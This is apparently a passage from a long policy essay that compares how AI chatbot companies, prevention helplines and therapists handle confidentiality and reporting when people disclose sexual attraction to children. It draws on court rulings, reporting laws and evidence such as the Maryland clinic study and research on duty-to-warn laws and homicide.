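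Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's exchanges with Claude, for three reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including the authorities. And Heppner had not consulted Claude to get legal advice from it, though the judge thought this was a closer question. Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

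A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan had reached the opposite result on work product. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so the plaintiff, who was representing herself, had not shown her work to an opponent by using one. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court recognised a privilege for a ChatGPT consultation about a commercial dispute.

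A person worried about attraction to children would need something closer to the privilege for psychotherapy, which the US Supreme Court recognised for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Heppner's case suggests that a chatbot user would struggle to claim it. Rakoff wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", for instance with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A company could remove his second objection by promising strict confidentiality, but that promise would not meet the requirement for a human relationship.

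### What therapists must report

A privileged conversation with a therapist can still lead to a report. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* (John, Mani and Jose, 2026) compares the rules in five countries, and Germany is a useful contrast.

| Country | Therapist's duty to report | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| India | Suspected child sexual abuse; the duty applies to everyone | None, and silence is punishable |
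| United States | Child abuse and imminent threats | Limited, and varies by state |
| Canada | Suspected abuse, or a child at risk of it | Some, as "at risk" is poorly defined |
| United Kingdom | Safeguarding duties in regulated services | Historically wide, but narrowing |
| Germany | No general duty | Wide, with secrecy as the default |

The table simplifies a great deal, especially for the United States, where each state writes its own law. In most states, a patient's attraction alone does not amount to suspected abuse, but past viewing of CSAM can require a report. California extended its law in 2014 so that therapists must report patients who admit to accessing such images online. Therapists challenged the change as a violation of their patients' privacy, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

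Canada's standard is vague, so two careful therapists could reach different conclusions about the same client. John and colleagues favour this discretion and note the Canadian emphasis on explaining the limits of confidentiality at intake. The discretion helps therapists but may not reassure clients, who have to guess how their therapist will use it.

German law, by contrast, makes it a crime for a doctor or psychologist to reveal a patient's secret without justification. Stephens and colleagues point out that Germany's Dunkelfeld project, one of the first treatment programmes for people with a sexual interest in children, developed in a country where clinicians are not required to report even ongoing abuse. German child-protection law does allow clinicians to inform the youth welfare office if a child is in danger and other ways of averting the danger have failed or seem hopeless.

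A chatbot company does not closely resemble any of these professionals. American mandated-reporter laws mostly apply to listed occupations such as teachers, doctors and therapists, so a chatbot does not take on a therapist's duties by sounding like one. The user also does not get a therapist's confidentiality or the chance to ask, before disclosing anything, what would lead to a report.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

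Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services on which users can encounter one another's content. Some chatbots qualify, for example because they search the web or let users share the characters they create. The Act as passed did not clearly cover purely private chatbots, but in 2026 the government announced plans to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules would not require providers to report a user for merely stating an attraction to children, because the statement is not illegal. Therapists may face stricter rules. John and colleagues described a statutory duty to report child sexual abuse as pending in January 2026.

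European Union data protection law gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and this would probably cover a disclosure of attraction to children. Users there get ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which operates under Irish law.

The EU's Digital Services Act may require more reporting than American law does. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must promptly tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty covers past, present and likely crimes, whether or not they involve images. It is not settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, its provider might have to report the man who fears he will abuse his partner's son, but would not have to report attraction without any sign of an offence.

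### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. One argument for this comes from the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee*. Patients who expect their therapist's notes to appear in court will not say incriminating things, so courts lose little evidence by recognising a privilege, and patients gain a chance of treatment. The same could be true of people who would confide in a chatbot. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) adds that, at least for legal work, chatbots should be treated consistently with online legal databases, since courts never held that lawyers gave up privilege by typing their theories into one.

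Ira Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay that Rakoff cites, that a chatbot has none of the obligations that justify privilege for professionals. A therapist who hears that a child is in danger must often act, and can lose their licence for acting badly. A broad privilege for chatbots would protect the user's secrets without any comparable safeguard for the child. Without an exception for people who use chatbots to plan abuse, it could also keep evidence against them out of court.

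The argument from *Jaffee* also depends on the empirical question of whether the lack of privilege keeps people quiet. A privilege would address only part of what at-risk users fear. It would stop a prosecutor from using a conversation in court, but reviewers could still read it and the company could still report it. A law that barred companies from voluntarily reporting users who disclose only an attraction would help these users more directly.

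### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Other proposals would instead require AI companies to report dangerous users even when no CSAM is involved. The attack at Tumbler Ridge has strengthened the case for this. Lee recounts that the government of British Columbia and victims' families have since sued OpenAI for negligence. A legal duty would replace each company's private judgement with a public standard that courts could interpret. It could also cover planned abuse that involves no images, which is a gap in federal law.

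The main danger is over-reporting. John and colleagues cite surveys in Australia and Canada in which professionals tended to over-report because they were unsure of the threshold, which diverted investigators from more serious cases. A chatbot company would have the same incentive to report when unsure, with many more conversations to assess and less ability to find out what a user meant. For this reason, OpenAI recommends human review before a report in its 2026 proposals and warns against burdening investigators with automated or low-confidence reports. It also wants legal protection for good-faith reporting, which would further reduce its risk from making mistaken reports.

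Requiring companies to scan conversations would also create a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and American courts have generally allowed evidence that companies found through their own voluntary searches. If the law compelled the searches, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and ask courts to exclude the results, which could make some abusers harder to convict.

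A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could apply only when a company already knows of a serious and imminent danger to a particular child, and it could state that attraction alone is never enough to require a report. The company would probably still have to report the man with his partner's son in the house.

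## What helplines and treatment programmes promise, compared with chatbots

A man who fears he will abuse his partner's son could contact a prevention helpline or a therapist instead of a chatbot. These services also report people, and very few promise to keep everything they are told confidential. But most try not to learn who is speaking, and they usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start.

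### Helplines that try not to learn names

In the United States, Stop It Now! runs a national helpline for adults worried about child sexual abuse, including abuse they might commit themselves. In *Get Help Now!*, it promises, "We maintain your confidentiality as long as you keep your anonymity." The helpline says it has no caller ID and collects no IP addresses from chats or emails. It asks callers not to identify anyone involved in abuse and warns that it may have to file a report if they do.

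Stop It Now! staff follow a more detailed set of rules, the *Reporting Tree*, last revised in June 2021. They report someone who calls about their own behaviour only if the caller says they have abused a child, are doing so now or have a detailed plan to, and also gives identifying information, such as the full names of the child and the adult and the place where it happened. Sexual thoughts about children do not meet this test, even if the caller gives a name.

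A director reviews every case that meets the criteria. On the phone, staff tell callers that confidentiality no longer applies and that a report may follow. By chat or email, they say that a report will go out within two hours. They may also offer to bring the local authorities into the call so that an adult who is abusing a child can turn himself in.

According to Stop It Now!'s *Helpline Manual*, helpline staff are not legally mandated reporters but choose to follow similar standards. They generally do not treat viewing CSAM as reportable, even when the caller is identifiable, because the helpline does not assume that every state requires such a report. The woman who confessed to ChatGPT that she had viewed abuse images could therefore probably give this helpline her name without being reported, while an AI company that received the same confession might have a legal duty to report her.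 Staff still count viewing CSAM as child sexual abuse, according to the manual, and tell such callers that they are committing a crime and need to stop.

One exception seems to conflict with the public promise. If someone calls repeatedly, says they are abusing children and gives no identifying details, staff may consider retrieving their phone number, email address or IP address. They would normally decide this after the second or third contact. At the next one, they would tell the caller that confidentiality is for people who want to take action to prevent abuse. The helpline says it does not collect this data, so it is unclear how staff could retrieve it. A phone company or chat supplier may hold it, or the practice may have changed since 2021. The exception is easy to defend, since a child is being abused and the caller is not stopping, but the helpline ought to mention it in its public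 promise.

Stop It Now! explains confidentiality to helpline users before they describe their problem. Its document *The Welcome and Conversation Tips* tells staff to interrupt callers who start their story before hearing the policy, and chat users see the policy on screen while they wait. If a caller is about to disclose something that staff may not be able to keep confidential, staff can say, "we are approaching the limit of my ability to maintain your confidentiality."

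That interruption may stop a caller who was about to name an abused child, and the authorities then lose information that could have led them to the child. The helpline would answer that many such people would never have called without the promise, and that staff can press people to act only if they call.

The British helpline of the same name, run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, has a wider exception. The foundation's *Signposting to our helpline* says that staff pass information to the relevant agencies if a caller gives identifying details and then discloses a crime or a risk of harm to anyone. Advisers explain this policy at the start of every call. The charity scrambles phone numbers and email addresses so that advisers never see them, and its *Helpline* says that the charity cannot see the IP addresses of live chat users.

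The service does keep records. *First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse* (Gregg, Kalebic and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked when it added live chat in 2020. Staff asked each new contact for a made-up first name, an age bracket and their real county, so that they could suggest local services. Each person received a number, which let advisers recognise returning contacts, link their files and review cases together. The researchers later analysed full chat transcripts after removing names and places. Anonymity here means that a person's file doesn't include their real name, though it may be quite detailed.

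Some of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's other services are not anonymous. When someone else refers a person for an assessment or treatment, the charity receives that person's name, address, date of birth, and medical and criminal offence data, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2020).

Australia's helpline makes the narrowest promise of the three. Jesuit Social Services, a charity, ran Stop It Now! Australia as a pilot from 2022, according to its *Stop It Now Australia works to keep children free from harm* (2026). The helpline became a national service in April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Offending prevention and intervention*. During the pilot, it told callers at the start that it would not ask their name or try to identify them. But it also told them that it might have to report what they disclosed if staff believed that child abuse, including online offending, had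 occurred or was likely to occur. It kept written notes of each call.

The law probably explains much of the difference. The Australian Government notes that in some parts of Australia, adults commit a crime if they fail to report child sexual abuse that they know about or reasonably suspect, and that this duty can apply to the general public.

Suppose the man gives one of these helplines his full name and says he is afraid of what he might do to the boy. Under the American rules, staff would probably not report him, because he has not described a detailed plan. They would ask what he can do to keep the boy safe, and help him make a plan in which he is never alone with a child. The British charity would probably pass on his details, because its exception covers any risk of harm. In Australia, the decision would depend on whether staff thought abuse was likely. If he gave no name, all three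 could still help him plan, but would struggle to send anyone to protect the boy.

### Therapists who know their clients

Germany's Kein Täter werden ("Don't become an offender") network, which grew out of the Dunkelfeld project, comes closer to offering real secrecy. Its therapists usually see clients weekly for one to two years, mostly in groups. The network's Hannover clinic calls its treatment anonymous in MHH's *'Do not become an offender'*, but over that time a therapist learns a great deal about a client, even without his real name. The main protection is the therapist's duty of secrecy.

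German therapists' duty of confidentiality covers all past sexual abuse of children that they learn about in treatment, as Kein Täter werden explains in its FAQ. A German client could admit to abusing a child and continue in therapy, while the same admission in the United States would usually lead to a report.

The promise is weaker when a child is in acute danger. The network then puts the child's welfare first, and the therapist works out steps with the client to end the danger. *Characteristics of the Users of Troubled Desire* (Schuler, Gieseler and colleagues, 2021) says these steps can include letting someone else keep watch on him, moving out of a shared home, taking medication that reduces sexual impulses or, as a last resort, entering a psychiatric clinic. Several of these measures could apply to the man who lives with his partner's son. All of them work better if the therapist knows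 the client, and most need his cooperation.

Talking for Change, a Canadian programme, also provides therapy that is not anonymous, but its therapists are bound by Canada's duty to report a child at risk, so clients don't get the secrecy that clients in Germany do. In Britain, Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Safeguarding and disclosure* suggests that therapists who know a client's identity consider whether a child is at risk now, whether the client is making progress, and how a disclosure might help the child and harm the client.

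In a Swedish drug trial for men with pedophilic disorder, only a research nurse could identify the participants. According to *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)*, the nurse checked each man's identity document at every visit to make sure the same man had come back. The medical records contained only a study number, and the other researchers never learned who the participants were. This arrangement allowed continuity of care while revealing each man's identity to far fewer people than might see a named file.

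### Anonymous help online

Troubled Desire, a website run by the Charité hospital in Berlin, offers self-assessment and self-help to people with a sexual interest in children. Schuler and colleagues report that it stores no IP addresses or server logs. It records each user's country unless the country has 100,000 inhabitants or fewer, because there a rare profession and a number of children might be enough to identify someone.

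The site also hosts a study in which users chat with a therapist. According to Troubled Desire's *Study Information* (2025), participants log in with a random PIN, and neither side learns the other's name. The hospital keeps the transcripts for ten years and shares anonymised copies with research partners in Spain and Berlin. If there are signs that a participant may harm someone, the study advises them to contact local emergency help, and the therapist can do little more.

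A related study's chat service for users in India has to adapt to local law. Everyone in India must report suspected child sexual abuse, and this duty also covers viewing CSAM. Charité's *Study Information* for the Indian chat states that staff will document a report, but that it will contain no name or address because the service has neither. Such a report formally satisfies the duty but gives the police almost nothing to investigate.

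If a participant reveals that he has sexually abused a child, or currently poses a risk of doing so, the therapist must make the anonymous report and end the chat. The participant can still use the self-help pages or pay for video therapy. The people most dangerous to children therefore lose their free therapist when they disclose this, and the authorities still don't know who they are. Participants can at least read about this rule on the study's information page before they agree to take part.

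Researchers can also warn people about reporting and still interview them anonymously. For *Identity under threat*, Nemcová, Schreier and colleagues (2026) told 32 CSAM users about mandatory reporting duties, then interviewed them by anonymous chat. They also list ReDirection, a programme from the Finnish organisation Protect Children, among the self-help options for this group. People work through its material by themselves, so they have no one to confess to.

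### The reasons the services give

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Need help to stop?* argues that a safe space lets callers be honest, so that advisers can fit their advice to each caller and make children safer. The American manual adds that many people would not make the first call without confidentiality. Kein Täter werden likewise says that, without confidentiality, therapy could not reach people unknown to the courts.

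*Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, a study of minors who sought help over their use of CSAM, suggests that anonymity may matter even more to teenagers than to adults, because face-to-face services would probably have to involve a parent or carer. About 277 minors applied to take part in roughly a year. A chatbot that might alert a linked parental account could deter the same teenagers.

These reasons are plausible and come from people who talk to at-risk users every day. But the services hear only from people who made contact, so they cannot tell how many others would have called under a stricter rule, or how many callers would have been just as frank without the promise.

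### The services and the chatbots compared

The last column of the table describes ChatGPT and Claude in their ordinary consumer versions.

| | Stop It Now helplines | Troubled Desire chat study | Kein Täter werden therapy | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity known | Only if the caller reveals it | No, users have a random PIN | The therapist knows the client in person | Usually, through the account; technical data in any case |
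| Record kept | Case notes; chat transcripts in the UK | Transcripts and questionnaires | Clinical records | The conversation, and sometimes safety scores |
| Who reads it | Helpline staff and sometimes researchers | The therapist and research partners | The treatment team | Software, then staff or contractors in some cases |
| Trigger for a report | US: abuse or a detailed plan, plus identifying details. UK: a crime or risk of harm, plus identifying details. Australia: a belief that abuse has happened or is likely | None stated; India requires an anonymous report | Past abuse stays secret; acute danger leads to protective steps | Apparent CSAM; beyond that, mostly the company's judgement |
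| When the user learns the rules | At the start of the call or chat | Before agreeing to take part | Published answers; therapists can explain in person | In a published policy, or on asking |
| Training of the listener | US: prevention specialists who are not clinicians. UK: a background in health, psychology, social work or criminal justice, plus helpline training | Therapists | Therapists with training in sexual disorders and regular supervision | No professional qualification |

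None of the helplines or treatment programmes lists attraction alone as a reason for a report, and neither does OpenAI or Anthropic. If these policies later changed, an AI company could usually report a user who had already disclosed attraction, but a helpline that does not know the caller's name could not.

Helplines and chatbots differ most in when people learn the confidentiality rules. Helpline callers hear them before describing the problem and can hang up. Chatbot users could read the privacy policy first, but they would have to find it and work out how its general clauses apply to what they want to disclose.

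The chatbot's great advantage is its constant availability. The American and British helplines are closed at weekends, and the Australian one is open only from Monday to Thursday. The man whose partner's son is staying for the weekend could reach none of them on Saturday night. The emergency services would answer, but he may be most afraid to call them.

### Assistants whose operator cannot read the chats

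A company could give users more privacy by making itself unable to read what they type. It could run the model on the user's own device, so that the conversation never reaches the company. It could also encrypt messages so that only sealed hardware can process them, and keep no readable copy afterwards.

Either design would protect an at-risk user from human review. It would also protect him from later policy changes and from orders like the one in the New York Times case, because a company cannot preserve or hand over text it never had in readable form. He might still not be anonymous, because the company may have his account and payment details. Anyone who can open his device may also be able to read the conversation there.

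A company that could not read chats from people seeking help would also be unable to detect a user who was planning to abuse a child, or one who had spent weeks trying to get sexual stories about children. It also could not notice when its model gave dangerous advice to people asking for help. In the Maine case, OpenAI could not have matched the suspect's known prompts to an account if it had been unable to read them.

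Section 2258A would not prevent a company from offering a chatbot whose chats it cannot read, since the company would rarely know of anything to report. The model could still refuse harmful requests, and software inside the sealed system could display a warning without anyone outside learning of it.

An operator would give up a lot by not monitoring a general-purpose assistant that can also produce images and fiction. It would give up less with a narrow tool that only talks to people who are worried about their attraction to children, because an abuser could misuse such a tool in fewer ways. Without monitoring, though, the operator would still miss a user who confessed to abusing a child that week.

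### Clinicians and handovers

An anonymous chat run by clinicians has almost the opposite blind spot. The therapist can read every word and may realise that a child is in danger, but cannot identify or locate the child. The therapist can still ask follow-up questions, notice evasive answers and keep pressing the user to get away from the child.

This kind of help is scarce. Charité's *Preventing desire from becoming a criminal offence* (2025) reports that 5,029 relevant people opened the application form for STOP-CSAM, the forerunner of the current chat study, and that 180 took part in its chat sessions. Applicants to the current study are warned that they may have to wait.

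Troubled Desire plans to develop AI support for therapists, along with a database of anonymised dialogues. This could allow therapists to help more people under the same privacy rules, provided a therapist remains responsible for each conversation. The drawback is that participants' confessions would be used in development, though the service tells them this in advance.

A chatbot can also send the user to people who are better placed to help. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Our 2024/25 Annual Report* mentions a deterrence chatbot that the foundation built with the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet, and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. General-purpose assistants could do something similar when a user discloses an attraction.

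If the chatbot only gives out a number or a link, the AI company does not learn what the user then tells the helpline, but it still has everything they typed beforehand. Sending the transcript to the helpline would spare the user from having to find the courage to disclose the attraction a second time. However, the transcript might contain the user's name or a child's, and the helpline could then have to make a report.

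The charity's advice to other organisations that get such calls would suit a chatbot fairly well. The charity asks their staff to commend the person for seeking help, avoid judging whether the behaviour is normal, and direct the person to the helpline, without letting them go into detail about fantasies or offences. A chatbot that followed this advice would collect fewer sensitive details, but it would also be less useful to the many people who will never call and to anyone who needs help while the helpline is closed.

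### When a user asks, "Will you report me?"

A general-purpose chatbot cannot truthfully assure users that they won't be reported. The company may keep the conversation, read it and pass it on, and the model has no control over this. "I can't report anyone" may be literally true of a model that has no means of contacting the police, but it is misleading, because the user is asking whether the company could report them.

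"Yes" is also wrong if he has disclosed only an attraction, because the published rules do not call for a report in that case and the answer could frighten him away from help. "This is confidential" might be the most harmful reply, since he could rely on it and say things he would otherwise have told only a lawyer or therapist.

For a service like ChatGPT, an accurate answer could be quite short:

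> I can't promise that nobody will report you. The company that runs this service stores our conversation, software checks it, and staff may read it. The company's published rules don't list being attracted to children as a reason for a report. The company does report people who try to get or make abuse images, and it may contact the authorities if it thinks a child is in danger. A court can also make it hand over chats. Some helplines will talk to you without asking who you are, and they'll explain their own limits first.

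The company would have to supply these facts and keep them up to date, because most of a model's information comes from training and the rules can change afterwards, as OpenAI's criteria for violence did. In an app another business has built on OpenAI's model, the answer would also have to cover that business's rules. If the model has no information about them, the answer should make that clear.

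By the time a user asks about the company's rules, he may already have disclosed what worries him. A chatbot could follow the helplines' example and give a shorter version of the notice as soon as the conversation turns to sexual feelings about children, before inviting any detail. Some users would stop typing, including a few who had nothing to fear from a report. But they would be responding to the company's real rules, and without the notice the company would be relying on their ignorance of those rules to get them to speak openly.

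An abuser would see the notice too, but it would tell him little that the published policies don't already if it left out the exact thresholds. Stop It Now! gives every caller a similar warning and evidently considers the risk worth taking.

When a child may be in immediate danger, the chatbot should give safety advice before the notice about the company's reporting rules. It should first tell the man with his partner's son in the house to get away from the boy now and have another adult look after him, or to call the emergency services if he cannot. The notice can follow in the same message.

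## What happened when reporting rules differed or changed

Researchers can test whether confidentiality brings in people who would otherwise stay away by comparing the same clinic before and after a change in the law. The closest thing to such a test with people who abuse children is a small study from Maryland.

### A clinic in Maryland

Maryland used to exempt psychiatrists who treated pedophiles from having to report child abuse, according to *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991). The state then removed the exemption in two steps. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) compared what happened at the Johns Hopkins Sexual Disorders Clinic before and after each step. The counts below come from the Los Angeles Times article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*.

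| Change in the law | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988: therapists must report abuse that a patient commits during treatment | Patients who disclosed such abuse | About 21 a year | 0 |
| 1989: therapists must also report abuse from before treatment | Abusers who referred themselves | About 7 a year (73 in 10 years) | 0 |

Berlin concluded that fewer abused children were identified after reporting became mandatory. Before 1988, about 21 patients a year told the clinic that they had abused a child while in treatment. The clinic did not have to report them, so the therapist knew about the abuse but the authorities may not have. Once reporting was required, no patient disclosed any such abuse, so the authorities learned of no additional children this way and therapists lost their chance to intervene. The counts do not measure how much abuse patients committed,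 which could have gone up or down.

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the zeros. If abusers had kept referring themselves at random at the old rate, the probability of seeing none would be less than 1 in 1,000 over a full year and about 1 in 40 over six months. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the length of the follow-up, which was short. The study appeared in April 1991, and Peters dates the wider duty to 1990, while the newspaper dates it to 1989.

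A bigger problem is that advice to patients changed along with the law. Peters describes a memo in which a prominent Maryland psychiatrist warned patients and prospective patients about the new duty and suggested that people who had molested children ask a lawyer to refer them. If the Johns Hopkins clinic's patients received this advice, some who would once have referred themselves may have come through a lawyer instead. Self-referrals could then have fallen to zero even if the clinic kept some of these patients.

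The study also had no comparison group, such as a similar clinic in a state that had not changed its law, to show whether self-referrals were falling anyway. Some abusers may have found a therapist elsewhere, perhaps one who took the duty to report less seriously. Appelbaum (1999), in *Child Abuse Reporting Laws*, cites a review of 12 studies in which an average of 40% of psychologists admitted failing to report at least one suspected case. Berlin was also a public critic of the law and was measuring its effects at his own university's clinic.

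Even so, a fall from 21 disclosures a year to none is hard to explain without the law. Patients most likely learned what their therapists would have to report and stopped telling them about it. These figures come from one clinic, so they don't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The two amendments also differ in what reports under them could achieve. A patient who abuses a child during treatment may well do it again, so a report could stop the abuse. The 1989 amendment also covered abuse from long ago. Appelbaum told the Los Angeles Times that such reports leave therapists wondering what the law is for, since the child may have grown up or left home. In his 1999 column, he discusses a proposal to let therapists who treat abusers decide whether a report is essential to protect a child. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught mental health professionals about reporting, wanted to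 keep the duty but have the authorities give abusers credit for seeking therapy. Patients would still have to trust the authorities to be lenient.

### Who comes forward in Canada

Referrals to Talking for Change, the Canadian programme that offers neither anonymity nor German-style secrecy, seem to contradict the Maryland results. Stephens and colleagues counted 162 adults referred to the programme between August 2021 and September 2024. Of these, 104 had referred themselves and doctors had referred the other 58.

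Staff explained the limits of confidentiality to 141 people in a screening call. Afterwards, 108 went on to a full assessment, 58 started therapy and 45 finished. Of the 33 who stopped after the call, 18 were ineligible because of their involvement with the law. So at most 15 of the 141, about one in ten, could have withdrawn at that stage because of what they heard about reporting.

The programme's broader records also show demand growing, from 45 referrals in 2022 to 73 in the first nine months of 2024. The reporting duty was in place throughout, so something else, probably publicity, strongly affects how many people come.

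The study shows that a programme like this can find clients under mandatory reporting, which many people had doubted. It cannot show how many people stay away, because nobody counts those who read about the programme but don't contact it. If 2% of men have some pedophilic interest, that is 20,000 in every million, so 162 referrals are compatible with almost any amount of deterrence. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare the programme with a similar one under a different law, or with itself before and after a change in the law.

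It is also hard to tell what the clients left out. Of the 40 clients for whom the researchers had detailed histories, 27 (67.5%) said they had deliberately looked for CSAM, which in this study includes drawings and other fictional material. Only four (10%) said they had committed a contact offence against a child that the authorities never found out about. Stephens and colleagues warn that the figures for contact offences are probably too low, because clients may have worried about being reported.

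A comparison with Germany, where therapists can keep past abuse secret, gives some support to that warning. Stephens and colleagues describe a follow-up of 56 people who completed therapy in the Dunkelfeld project. Before treatment, 82.1% had used CSAM and 46.4% had committed contact offences against children. The German rate is only slightly higher than the Canadian one for CSAM use, but more than four times as high for contact offences. Canadian clients have more reason to hide contact offences, because these can trigger a report, while past CSAM use usually does not.

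This is weak evidence because the two groups differ in many ways. Talking for Change turned away people with recent legal trouble over sexual offences, and its figure counts only undetected abuse. The German project's promise of secrecy may also have attracted more people who had abused a child, in which case the difference comes from who took part and not from what they admitted. The reporting duty could be part of the explanation in either case.

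When Canadian clients disclosed past offences, this rarely led to a report, though they could hardly have counted on that in advance. In most cases, either the victim was now an adult and no child was at risk, the authorities had already investigated, or the therapist had too little information to file a report.

The Maryland and Canadian findings are compatible if a reporting duty mainly deters the people it covers. The Maryland clinic counted abusers, all of whom had done something that the new law required their therapists to report. Most Canadian clients said they had never touched a child, so they had less to lose by seeking therapy, although they could not be sure how a therapist would interpret "at risk".

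### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

A larger body of data comes from another exception to therapists' confidentiality. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar murdered her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim in such cases. Many states followed with a mandatory duty to warn, while others only allowed therapists to break confidentiality (a "discretionary duty").

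Since states acted in different years, the economist Griffin Edwards could compare homicide rates before and after each change. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used data from 1981 to 2003 and a model that amounts to this:

> log of homicide rate = *a* × mandatory duty + *b* × discretionary duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Each of the two duty variables is 1 when a state has that duty in law and 0 when it does not. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes national swings in crime. The controls include unemployment, police spending and measures of cocaine use. The number *a* measures how much homicide rose or fell in states that adopted a mandatory duty, beyond what these other factors would predict.

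Homicide rose by about 5% under mandatory laws. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), the published article, reports an increase of 0.4 in the homicide rate, which the earlier version defines as killings per 100,000 people. Discretionary laws had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect. When Edwards excluded murders by strangers, the estimate for mandatory laws grew by around seven percentage points, as one would expect if the laws matter most when a patient can name the victim. Manslaughter, car theft, larceny and robbery showed no consistent link with the laws, which makes it less likely that the rise in homicide was part of a general crime wave in the states that passed them.

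Edwards's explanation is that patients keep violent thoughts to themselves or avoid therapy, and that therapists avoid dangerous patients, any of which could leave a violent person untreated. The model does not test whether any of these happens. Edwards cites surveys in which 25% of therapists, and later 60%, thought patients had become more reluctant to talk, but notes that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

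The effect is large enough to be a reason for doubt. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, these people would have to commit 50% more homicides to raise the total by 5%. That is a large increase for a law that applies only when a patient makes a serious threat, usually against an identifiable person. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it also includes people who would have gone to therapy if the law did not exist.

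The estimate was also almost twice as large in an early draft, which Behar (2010) publicised in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. Many states adopted their laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in some cities, and there are few good measures of crack use by state. If crack raised killings more in the adopting states and the controls missed this, the estimated effect of the laws would include some killings caused by crack.

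Reviewers disagree about which states have a mandatory duty. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014) point out in *The Tarasoff Rule* that Edwards counted 33 and another review only 27, because they treated states differently where courts had hinted at a duty without imposing one. Johnson and colleagues also cite a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law, and many thought the duty was broader than it was. This confusion weakens the case that a law's exact wording affects homicides. It also suggests how a law could keep more patients from speaking openly than its actual terms would, if therapists tell them the duty is broader than it is.

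A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found that teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with duty-to-warn laws, while adult suicides did not change. If the laws had driven many adults out of treatment, one might expect adult suicides to rise too. The difference may mean that some groups care more about confidentiality than others, but it could also be due to chance.

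Research on duty-to-warn laws makes it plausible, but does not establish, that breaking confidentiality can lead to deaths. It also provides little evidence about child sexual abuse, a different crime with different offenders.

### When more reports come in

Other studies of reporting laws have found a benefit that would never appear in the data of a clinic for abusers. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* mentions that reports of child sexual abuse in Western Australia rose almost fourfold after the state made reporting compulsory. In Canada, abused people were more likely to have had contact with a child protection organisation if they were born after 1965, when Ontario passed the country's first such law.

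The Canadian result may partly reflect changing attitudes, because contact also increased in provinces that had not yet passed a law. More reports also don't necessarily mean that more abused children were found. But teachers, doctors and police officers can notice abuse without a confession from the abuser. A broad reporting law could therefore bring many more children to the authorities' attention even while abusers in therapy say less, so the Maryland and Australian figures could both be right.

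Reporting duties may also deter victims from seeking help. John and colleagues cite evidence that adolescents in India avoid sexual health and counselling services because of the country's universal reporting duty.

These findings point towards a narrower reporting rule for therapists who treat abusers than for teachers. A therapist whose patients stop talking may lose the only source of information, while a teacher who reports a bruise or a child's remark gives up little future information.

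### From a clinic to a chatbot

Edwards notes that laws like these can change behaviour only if people know about them. In Maryland, at least one psychiatrist wrote to patients about the new duty, and Talking for Change explains its limits before anyone starts therapy. Some chatbot users will not know the rules, while others may assume that any mention of attraction is reported directly to the police. A company's rule could therefore have a much smaller average effect than Maryland's law but an equally large effect on the most fearful users.

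A man who referred himself to the Johns Hopkins clinic revealed his reason for coming by doing so, whereas a chatbot user may have been asking for recipes and help with work emails for months and only has to decide whether to disclose an attraction to children as well. The rules are therefore unlikely to reduce the number of users. If they have an effect, it should look more like the fall in disclosures among Maryland's existing patients.

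What people have done probably also affects what they disclose. If a reporting duty mainly deters disclosure by the people it covers, chatbot users would be likely to hide past offences and current danger more often than an attraction they have never acted on. That would be reassuring for the many who have not offended, but only if they can tell what would be reported. Canadian therapists can explain this to each client. AI companies' policies leave much of it to the company's discretion, so discretionary duty-to-warn laws are a closer parallel than mandatory ones, but Edwards's estimate for the discretionary laws is too imprecise to be much help.

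A therapist can also limit the damage from a report by discussing it with the patient first. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand found that it helped the relationship or made no difference, whereas unannounced warnings harmed it. An AI company that reports a user without notice can't limit the damage this way. It may have good reasons, since advance notice could let an abuser destroy evidence or pressure a child, but other users who hear about the report may conclude that it could happen to them.

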